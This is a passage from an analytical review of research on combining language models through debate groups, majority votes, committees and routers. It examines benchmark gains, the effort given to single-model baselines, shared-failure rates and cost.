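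The decline is also small. From its best round to its last, the smaller group lost four right answers out of 120 on AIME and three out of 344 on LiveCodeBench, and the larger group lost one out of 90. Chance alone would produce some decline when counting from the best round. The January formula, which used *t* where the new one has *t* − 1, also fitted its data well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the new formula is right.

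### The groups against their best members

The introduction to the October version reports relative gains of 48%, 23% and 75% for the groups over their average member. The table also compares the groups with their best member.

| | AIME, smaller group | AIME, larger group | LiveCodeBench, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 53.9 | 73.3 | 40.8 |
| Best member | 74.2 (GPT-OSS-20B) | 81.1 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 52.9 (Gemma-3-12B) |
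| Group, with the stopping rule | 80.0 | 90.0 | 71.2 |
| Average rounds used | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Group, best round | 82.5 (round 6) | 91.1 (round 5) | 71.8 (round 5) |
| Group, last round | 79.2 (round 7) | 90.0 (round 8) | 70.9 (round 7) |

The groups beat their best members by 5.8, 8.9 and 18.3 points. The smaller group's best member also differs between the two benchmarks. Gemma is the best on LiveCodeBench but scores only 23.3% on AIME, so a user who chose it for mathematics because of its coding score would have gotten poor results.

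The two AIME leads could be luck. Over four runs through the 30 problems, the smaller group gave 96 right answers out of 120 and GPT-OSS-20B gave 89, a difference of less than two problems per run. The larger group led by eight answers out of 90 over three runs. Even if every attempt counted as a new problem, the standard error of each difference would be about five percentage points, so neither lead reaches two standard errors. The actual uncertainty is larger, because repeated attempts at one problem provide less information than attempts at different problems.

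The test of the vote budget has the same weakness. The smaller group's best round on AIME scored 82.5% with the budget and its square roots and 78.3% without them, a difference of five answers out of 120. The scoring rule may well help, but this difference is weak evidence that it does.

### The coding baseline

The lead on LiveCodeBench is 63 problems out of 344, far too many to be luck. The doubt here is about the single-model scores.

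When Qwen3-8B worked alone, it returned nothing on 204 of the 344 problems, which the researchers counted as wrong. It solved 113 of the other 140 (81%), or 32.8% of all problems. In the group, where the program retried failed requests, Qwen failed to submit an answer less than 1% of the time, and its first-round answers were right on 53.2% of all problems. It had not seen any other model's work before answering in that round, so the improvement came from the way the program ran it.

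Correcting Qwen's score would barely change the comparison, because 53.2% is almost the same as Gemma's 52.9%. But GPT-OSS-20B may have had similar trouble. It scored 36.6% on these problems, well below Gemma, even though it scored more than three times as high as Gemma on AIME. One possible cause is the limit of 16,000 tokens per call, which a model that reasons at length can use up before writing any code. The paper doesn't give GPT-OSS-20B's first-round score inside the group, which would show whether it had this trouble.

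The group's first-round accuracy was 61.9%, nine points above the best member's solo score. The models had only rated each other's drafts by then, so half of the 18-point lead can't have come from repeated discussion. Some of that half probably came from choosing good drafts, and some may have come from the better conditions inside the group.

The other half is more convincing, because accuracy rose from 61.9% to 71.2% within the same runs and under the same conditions. It rose even though 37% of Qwen's ratings were missing, which often left an answer with only one judge. Reading criticism and trying again evidently helped. But a single model might also improve if it could criticize and rewrite its own program several times, and the coding experiment did not test this.

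### Groups made of copies

On AIME, the researchers did run the protocol with three copies of one model. These are the best-round scores.

| | Three copies of a Qwen model | Three different models |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | 72.4 (Qwen3-8B) | 82.5 |
| Larger models | 88.9 (Qwen3-Next-80B) | 91.1 |

The paper concludes that the improvement comes from using different models, and says each group of copies used the "best performing model". But the copies were of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B, and both had a stronger alternative. GPT-OSS-20B scored 10 points higher than Qwen3-8B on AIME, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.2 points higher than Qwen3-Next-80B. Qwen3-8B was also the least reliable member of the smaller group, failing to submit an answer in 11% of its AIME turns, and a group of three copies has this problem in every member.

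The results for the larger models suggest that mixing different models mattered little. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B came within 2.2 points (two answers out of 90) of the mixed group and beat GPT-OSS-120B's single answer by 7.8 points. Most of the mixed group's lead over its best member could therefore come from the protocol and the extra computation.

The paper also reports two different scores for a single answer from Qwen3-Next-80B, 78.9% and 70.0%. The difference is as large as the group's lead over its best member.

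The copies had different personas, such as a creative mathematician and a rigorous one, and Pecerskis and Smirnovs speculate that this made the larger copies behave like different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested a similar idea by prompting eight attempts at competition problems with different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. None of these prompt changes moved the score by more than about two points, while replacing GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-OSS-120B raised it by eight.

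### The best member with the same effort

The smaller group produces six texts per round (three answers and three sets of ratings), so 3.8 rounds take about 23 texts. GPT-OSS-20B's 74.2% comes from a majority vote over three answers, and GPT-OSS-120B's 81.1% comes from one answer. Repeated sampling with a comparable number of texts would be a much stronger baseline.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, tested majority voting over repeated answers from GPT-OSS-20B on the same 30 problems, also at medium reasoning effort. They generated at least 80 answers per problem. A single answer was right 74.4% of the time, and a majority vote over five was right 85.4% of the time. They estimate that a vote over unlimited answers would reach 90.0%. So a vote over five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller group's best member, beat that whole group even in its best round, and a vote over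 many answers would match the larger group.

Komiyama and colleagues allowed much longer answers than Pecerskis and Smirnovs did, and removed those from which their program couldn't extract a result. Pecerskis and Smirnovs also made every model less likely to reuse words it had already written, which may hurt in mathematics, where a derivation has to repeat its symbols. Their 74.2% for a vote over three answers is no better than a single answer in the other experiment, so something in their setup probably lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score, and it may have lowered the group's score too.

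An even simpler alternative is to raise a single model's reasoning effort. The GPT-OSS models have three settings for it, and both groups used the middle one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), raising the setting from medium to high increases GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 72.1% to 91.7%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 80.0% to 92.5%. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller group's best member, thus scores higher with one answer at the high setting than either group did.

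This also weakens the argument that the smaller group is economical because it runs on three consumer graphics cards. GPT-OSS-20B needs only one. At high effort, it writes more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem on average. In January, Pecerskis and Smirnovs measured about 250 tokens per second on their cards and put the time for four rounds at 194 seconds. At 250 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens would take about 80 seconds.

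### A fair control

A fair test of the mixed groups would first run three copies of GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-OSS-120B with the same protocol, prompts, token limits and retries. If the mixed group still won, its lead would be due to the mixture. A second control would use the group's whole token budget to generate independent answers from its best member, with the reasoning effort set as high as the budget allows, and choose the most common answer. For code, where matching answers can't be counted, the same model could rate its own drafts. Both controls would need several hundred problems instead of 30.

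*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses a similar design. Each model answers each of 150 problems from recent mathematics competitions 16 times, and the majority vote is its baseline. Eight more answers, from either the same model or a helper model, can overturn that vote if enough of them agree on a different answer. Comparing the two sources shows what a different model adds beyond more attempts. The paper also includes a vote over the helper's eight answers alone, in case the helper is simply the better model. Its uncertainty estimates keep all results for the same problem together, so repeated attempts don't count as new evidence.

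Komiyama and colleagues made this kind of comparison for voting without discussion. They combined models in groups of three and used the 2024 AIME problems to set the weight of each model's votes. They then compared each mixture with its best member on the 2025 problems, with unlimited samples for both. The mixture tied or beat the best member in 106 of 165 groups (64%) and did worse in the other 59. Ties are common with only 30 problems.

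## How often every model is wrong on the same question

A vote can beat the group's strongest model only on questions that this model gets wrong and at least one other model gets right. The number of such questions is the most that any vote could gain over the strongest model. A user can count them before building a group, using only each model's own answers to a set of labeled questions.

### The limit on selection

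The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions on which every member is wrong. A vote returns one of the members' answers, so on those questions it returns a wrong one, whatever the voting rule. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, which is the oracle accuracy. If the best member's accuracy is *a*, the largest possible gain over it is

$$(1-\beta) - a = (1-a) - \beta$$

The right-hand side is the best member's error rate minus the errors that every member shares. So β is never larger than the best member's error rate, and a low β doesn't guarantee a large gain, because the best member may already be close to the limit.

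*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies the limit to weighted votes, to routers (programs that send each question to one model) and to cascades (which ask a stronger model when a cheap model's answer seems uncertain). The limit also applies to discussion among models, as long as the final answer is one that one of the models gave.

Tian and colleagues tested a group of four models on GPQA-Diamond. At least one model was right on 95.5% of the questions, which is the limit on the group's score. Gemini, the best of the four, scored 85.9%, so the group could have gained at most 9.6 points over it, or 19 questions. It gained 1.5 points, or three questions. On the other 16, at least one model had the right answer but the group chose a wrong one. The 9.6 points is approximate because the 95.5% comes from agents that could read each other's answers and the 85.9% from Gemini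 working alone.

Synthesis can produce a right answer even when every model is wrong. If the answer is the sum of two quantities and two models each get a different one wrong, both totals are wrong, but a third model that reads both derivations can combine the correct parts. Agents that revise their answers before voting can also introduce a right answer that none of them gave at first, as Claude did on the quasar question.

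Tian and colleagues' system also ends in a rewrite, so it could score above 95.5%. But on GPQA-Diamond the group missed all nine questions that no agent got right, so the rewrite apparently corrected none of them.

### Joint failures among 67 models

Chen measured β on several kinds of task for a much larger group of 67 models from 21 developers. Not every model answered every question, so Chen used only questions with complete results, and the number of models varies. The percentages below include 95% confidence intervals for β.

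| | Models | Questions | Missed by all | β | Interval | Best model | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2 | 3.0–8.1 | 83.6 | 11.2 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9 | 2.6–17.6 | 82.5 | 9.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond, with options | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0–3 | 84.6 | 15.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond, without options | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7 | 6.2–22.0 | about 77 | about 10 |

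The intervals are wide because there were so few questions that every model got wrong. Even with a count of zero, values of β up to roughly 3% remain plausible. If β were 2.8%, the chance of finding no such questions among 130 would be 0.972 to the power of 130, or about 2.5%.

Chen describes the limit as holding groups back in mathematics and programming but not in multiple-choice science. The contrast looks smaller in the last column. On MATH-500, about two thirds of the questions that the best model missed were answered correctly by at least one other model, so a perfect selector would still have gained 11.2 points.

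The best single-model scores in the table are low for mid-2026, so the possible gains look larger than they would be with the newest models. Chen left the newest reasoning models out of the GPQA comparison because their results were incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.5% on that benchmark elsewhere, so a group that included it could gain at most 4.5 points over its score.

On MATH-500, Chen excluded the versions of models that reason at length before answering. One such model, DeepSeek's R1, had scored 97.3% on the full benchmark in January 2025. The share of questions that every model gets wrong, β, can't exceed the best model's error rate, so adding R1 would bring β below 3% if the 330 questions are typical of the benchmark.

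### The same questions without options

The two GPQA rows come from an experiment in which Chen removed the answer options and asked the models to write their own answers. Five other model calls then decided by majority vote whether each answer matched the official one, and no model judged its own answers. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%.

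Models can work backwards from the options in multiple-choice questions, and lucky guesses among those options inflate oracle accuracy. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question would be less than one in a million.

The 12.7% depends heavily on the judging. When Chen required all five judges to accept an answer, every model got the same 19 questions wrong instead of ten, and β was 24.1%. When one judge was enough, every model got the same three wrong, and β was 3.8%. The multiple-choice figure also comes from more models, and a larger group is more likely to include a right answer. Removing the options can make a question unanswerable, for example if it asks which of several listed compounds fits a description.

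Chen could use only 79 of the 130 questions because at least one model gave no usable answer to each of the other 51. The models that did answer those 51 did worse on them than on the 79, so the true β may be higher. β stayed above zero under every judging rule, which makes the direction of the change convincing, but its size is uncertain.

Chen concludes that the answer format, rather than the subject, determines how often all models fail together. A larger medical experiment, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), complicates this conclusion. It gave twelve models 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Every model missed the same 107, so β was 3.5%, with an interval of about 2.9% to 4.2%.

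The rate differed greatly between benchmarks with the same format, from 0.9% on questions from the US medical licensing exam to 4.8% on questions from Indian entrance exams. It was highest, at 8.4%, on PubMedQA, where the only options are yes, no and maybe. If twelve models guessed independently among three options, all twelve would be wrong on less than 1% of the questions. The models were evidently not guessing, and on 94 of the 107 questions at least eight of them chose the same wrong option.

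Some of those options may have been correct. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 review the answer keys, and it judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Without these 65 questions, β would be about 1.4%. Doctors would have to check these judgments, because the reviewer is a language model and may share misconceptions with the other twelve. A faulty answer key makes every model fail at once, however different the models are, and any measured β will include such cases. To guard against this in the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the tests.

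### Why pairwise correlation does not reveal β

Researchers more often report the error correlation, ρ, which measures how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same questions. For two models, ρ and the error rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> determine β exactly:

$$\beta = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on 12%.

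Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to test whether pairing models from different families avoids shared mistakes. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models whether each model treated a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type of probe, different-family pairs again had a lower correlation (0.35 compared with 0.42), but they accepted a larger share of the same false claims (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

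This can happen because of the formula's first term: a partner from another family may make more errors, even if those errors are less correlated. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, and the average difference between same-family and mixed pairs was tiny compared with that range. Gorbett and colleagues measured probes rather than written answers. For written answers on MMLU-Pro, Chen found an even smaller family effect, with average correlations of 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

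With three or more models, the pairwise correlations no longer determine β at all. Chen's proof uses two groups of three models, which can be written out as four equally common questions:

| | Group A: models 1, 2, 3 | Group B: models 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right, right, right | wrong, wrong, wrong |
| Question 2 | right, wrong, wrong | wrong, right, right |
| Question 3 | wrong, right, wrong | right, wrong, right |
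| Question 4 | wrong, wrong, right | right, right, wrong |

In both groups, every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair is wrong together on one. Independent errors would give the same result, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But on every question, at least one model in Group A is right, so its β is zero, while all the models in Group B are wrong on one question, so its β is 25%.

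The example also shows a limitation of β. It gives the most that selection could achieve, but a vote may do much worse. If the wrong models agree with each other, a majority vote is right on one question in four in Group A and on three in four in Group B, even though Group A has the higher limit.

### Two views of the tail

In practice, it may still be possible to estimate β from pairs of models, because real errors may follow a simpler pattern than this example. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) argue in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that real errors do follow a simpler pattern. They use a Gaussian copula, which gives every model a hidden score for each question, drawn from a bell curve, and counts the model as wrong if its score falls below a threshold. They set each model's threshold to match its error rate, and the correlations between scores to match how often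 each pair is wrong together.

Turkmen and colleagues fitted this to 12 models on medical questions and 13 on MMLU, and simulated how many models would be wrong on the same question. The simulated counts closely matched the real ones, including in the rare cases where nearly every model was wrong.

Chen fitted the same kind of copula to 67 models on MATH-500 and found that it predicted too few joint failures. It predicted a β of 2.1% with one average correlation for all pairs, and 2.3% with a separate correlation for every pair. The measured β was 5.2%, about 2.5 times the first prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). On the programming problems, the measured β was 3.1 times the prediction (interval 1.5 to 6.2).

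An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the gap on MATH-500 at 32 times because it used the wrong correlation. The models' right-or-wrong records had an average correlation of 0.53, but the hidden scores must have a correlation of 0.78 to produce such records. Using 0.53 in the copula greatly underestimates β.

Chen's explanation for the remaining gap is that some questions defeat every model for a common reason. Let π be the share of such questions, and suppose that on all the others each of *m* models is wrong independently with probability *q*. Then

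$$\beta = \pi + (1-\pi)\,q^m$$

With π at 5% and *q* at 20%, β is 8.8% for two models and 5.8% for three. Adding more models brings β closer to 5% but never below it. A Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairs predicts that β keeps falling toward zero, so its error grows as models are added. Chen found that the ratio of measured to predicted β rose from 1.0 for two models to 2.5 for 67.

The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Turkmen and colleagues had 12 or 13 models, and their questions were true-or-false statements, so a guess was right half the time. They also judged the fit by comparing charts, a method that could miss a moderate error in a rare event. For a group of three or four models, the copula's error should be small. The labeled questions a user needs to estimate the correlations are also enough to count the joint failures directly.

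### Equal and unequal members

Chen also tested how much of the possible gain a simple vote achieves. Chen took all 455 groups of three that can be drawn from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. The vote averaged 2 points below the best member on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 10 points below on MMLU-Pro. There was room to improve on MMLU-Pro, where the best of the 15 models scored 85.0% and at least one was right on 97.0% of the questions. The votes did worse because in many groups two weaker members could outvote a strong one.

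Groups with less correlated errors lost somewhat less on MMLU-Pro, but the interval for this effect included zero. When models differ in strength, low correlation may just mean that one of them makes many mistakes the others don't.

Chen used six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro. He compared groups of three answers from different models with three samples from the best model, an arrangement that Li and colleagues called Self-MoA. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples. The mixed groups scored 2.7 points higher on average.

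A standard formula gives a rough idea of why. If *k* equally reliable numerical estimates have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them leaves this fraction of the original error variance:

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

Three estimates with a correlation of 0.80 still have 87% of the variance of one, while three with a correlation of 0.42 have 61%.

This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a mixture beat repeated samples of its best member, but the evidence is thin. Chen used 100 to 200 questions per benchmark, so a lead of 2.7 points is only three to five questions. The mixed group led by 1 to 5 points in all 60 ways of dividing up the samples, but these divisions reuse the same answers, so they are not 60 separate experiments. On MATH-500 the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Chen describes the effect as supported in one setting but not established. The members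 were also only loosely matched in quality, with a spread of 12.5 points, although this should have worked against the mixture.

### Choosing members for what they add

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models made independent errors, the best group of a given size would contain the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, the second most accurate model may add little because it repeats the first one's mistakes. Their method starts with the most accurate model. At each step, it adds the model whose answers most reduce uncertainty about the correct answer, on average, given the answers of the models already chosen. This average reduction is called mutual information.

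The test used true-or-false statements made from multiple-choice questions. Each question gave two statements, one with the correct option and one with a wrong option. The models had to reply with a single word, without reasoning. The table shows error rates in percent.

| | Medical questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model alone | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| Most accurate models as a group | 17.0 (five models) | 14.9 (six) |
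| Members chosen by information | 16.3 (five) | 14.1 (six) |
| All models | 18.8 (twelve) | 17.1 (thirteen) |

On the medical questions, the three most accurate models were all from OpenAI. The method chose two of them and then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were weaker but had less correlated errors. A rival method that penalized all similarity between answers went further and picked Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, as its second member. When those two members voted and a coin flip settled disagreements, the error rate rose to 26.4%.

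The chosen groups beat their best member by 0.8 and 1.0 points. This is a small gain for five or six times as many calls, and the comparison doesn't include repeated samples from the best model. Turkmen and colleagues also tried every group size on the test questions, and the table lists the most successful sizes.

For each of these groups, the program looked up the models' combination of answers in a set of labeled examples and returned whichever verdict had been right more often for that combination, instead of taking an ordinary vote. Five models can produce 32 combinations, but twelve can produce 4,096, many of which rarely or never appeared in the examples. This is the main reason using all the models raised the error rate. On the medical questions, a vote weighted by accuracy did somewhat better with all twelve, but its error rate of 18.2% was still higher than the best single model's.

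Even a perfect combination rule would run out of improvements. For an unlimited number of equally accurate models whose hidden scores all have the same correlation ρ, Turkmen and colleagues prove that the error rate levels off at

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Here *a* is each model's accuracy and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.55, the average among the medical models studied, voting would reduce the error rate from 20% to no lower than 12.8%, however many models voted.

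### What the extra calls buy

Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the cost of every answer, which few papers in this field do. A majority vote of their twelve models scored 88.0%, and the best single model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 88.3%. The difference could easily be luck (p = 0.47), but the vote cost 10.2 times as much, about $61 for all the questions compared with $6. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 86.8% for 84 cents, so the vote scored 1.2 points higher than that model at about 72 times the cost.

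Nananukul and Kejriwal then tried every possible committee. The best had four members, scored 89.4% and cost 3.1 times as much as Qwen alone. It beat Qwen by 1.1 points, or about 34 questions. They picked it from hundreds of committees using the same questions they scored it on, so they present 89.4% as an upper bound. There are 495 ways to choose four models out of twelve, and taking the highest of so many scores favors committees that got lucky. If a committee and Qwen differed in correctness on 5% of the questions, chance alone would typically move the gap between them by 0.4 points. Among the six smaller models, no committee beat the best member.

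*SLMJury* reports a similar result for small models that judge whether a solution is correct. It tested all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The most accurate jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference of about 39 judgments out of 64,824, which is well within sampling error. The jury needed three times as many model runs. All ten juries scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

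*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 6.2 points below the best model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so voting often reinforced their errors.

| | Best member | Limit, 1 − β | Possible gain | Actual gain |
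|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, four models, GPQA-Diamond | 85.9 | 95.5 | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, twelve models, medicine | 88.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | −0.3 |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5 | 98.4 | 7.9 | −6.2 |

The possible gains in these three groups are almost the same, but the actual gains differ by nearly eight points. The models in the first group read each other's answers before voting, while the other two groups only counted answers. The groups also differ in their models and questions, so the table can't show which voting method is better.

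Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest instead sending each question to the model most likely to answer it, or asking a second model only when the first is unsure. Chen tested the first idea with four routers on the easier mixture of benchmarks, and the most successful scored only 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best model alone. Another router, GPT-5-mini, was given a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the best model. Apparently, it is hard to predict from a question's wording which model will get it right.

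The second idea worked better as a way to save money. Chen had the cheap GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. On held-out questions, this was 11.4 points more accurate than passing the same number of questions to Opus at random. Chen aimed to approach Opus's accuracy at a lower cost, not to exceed it.
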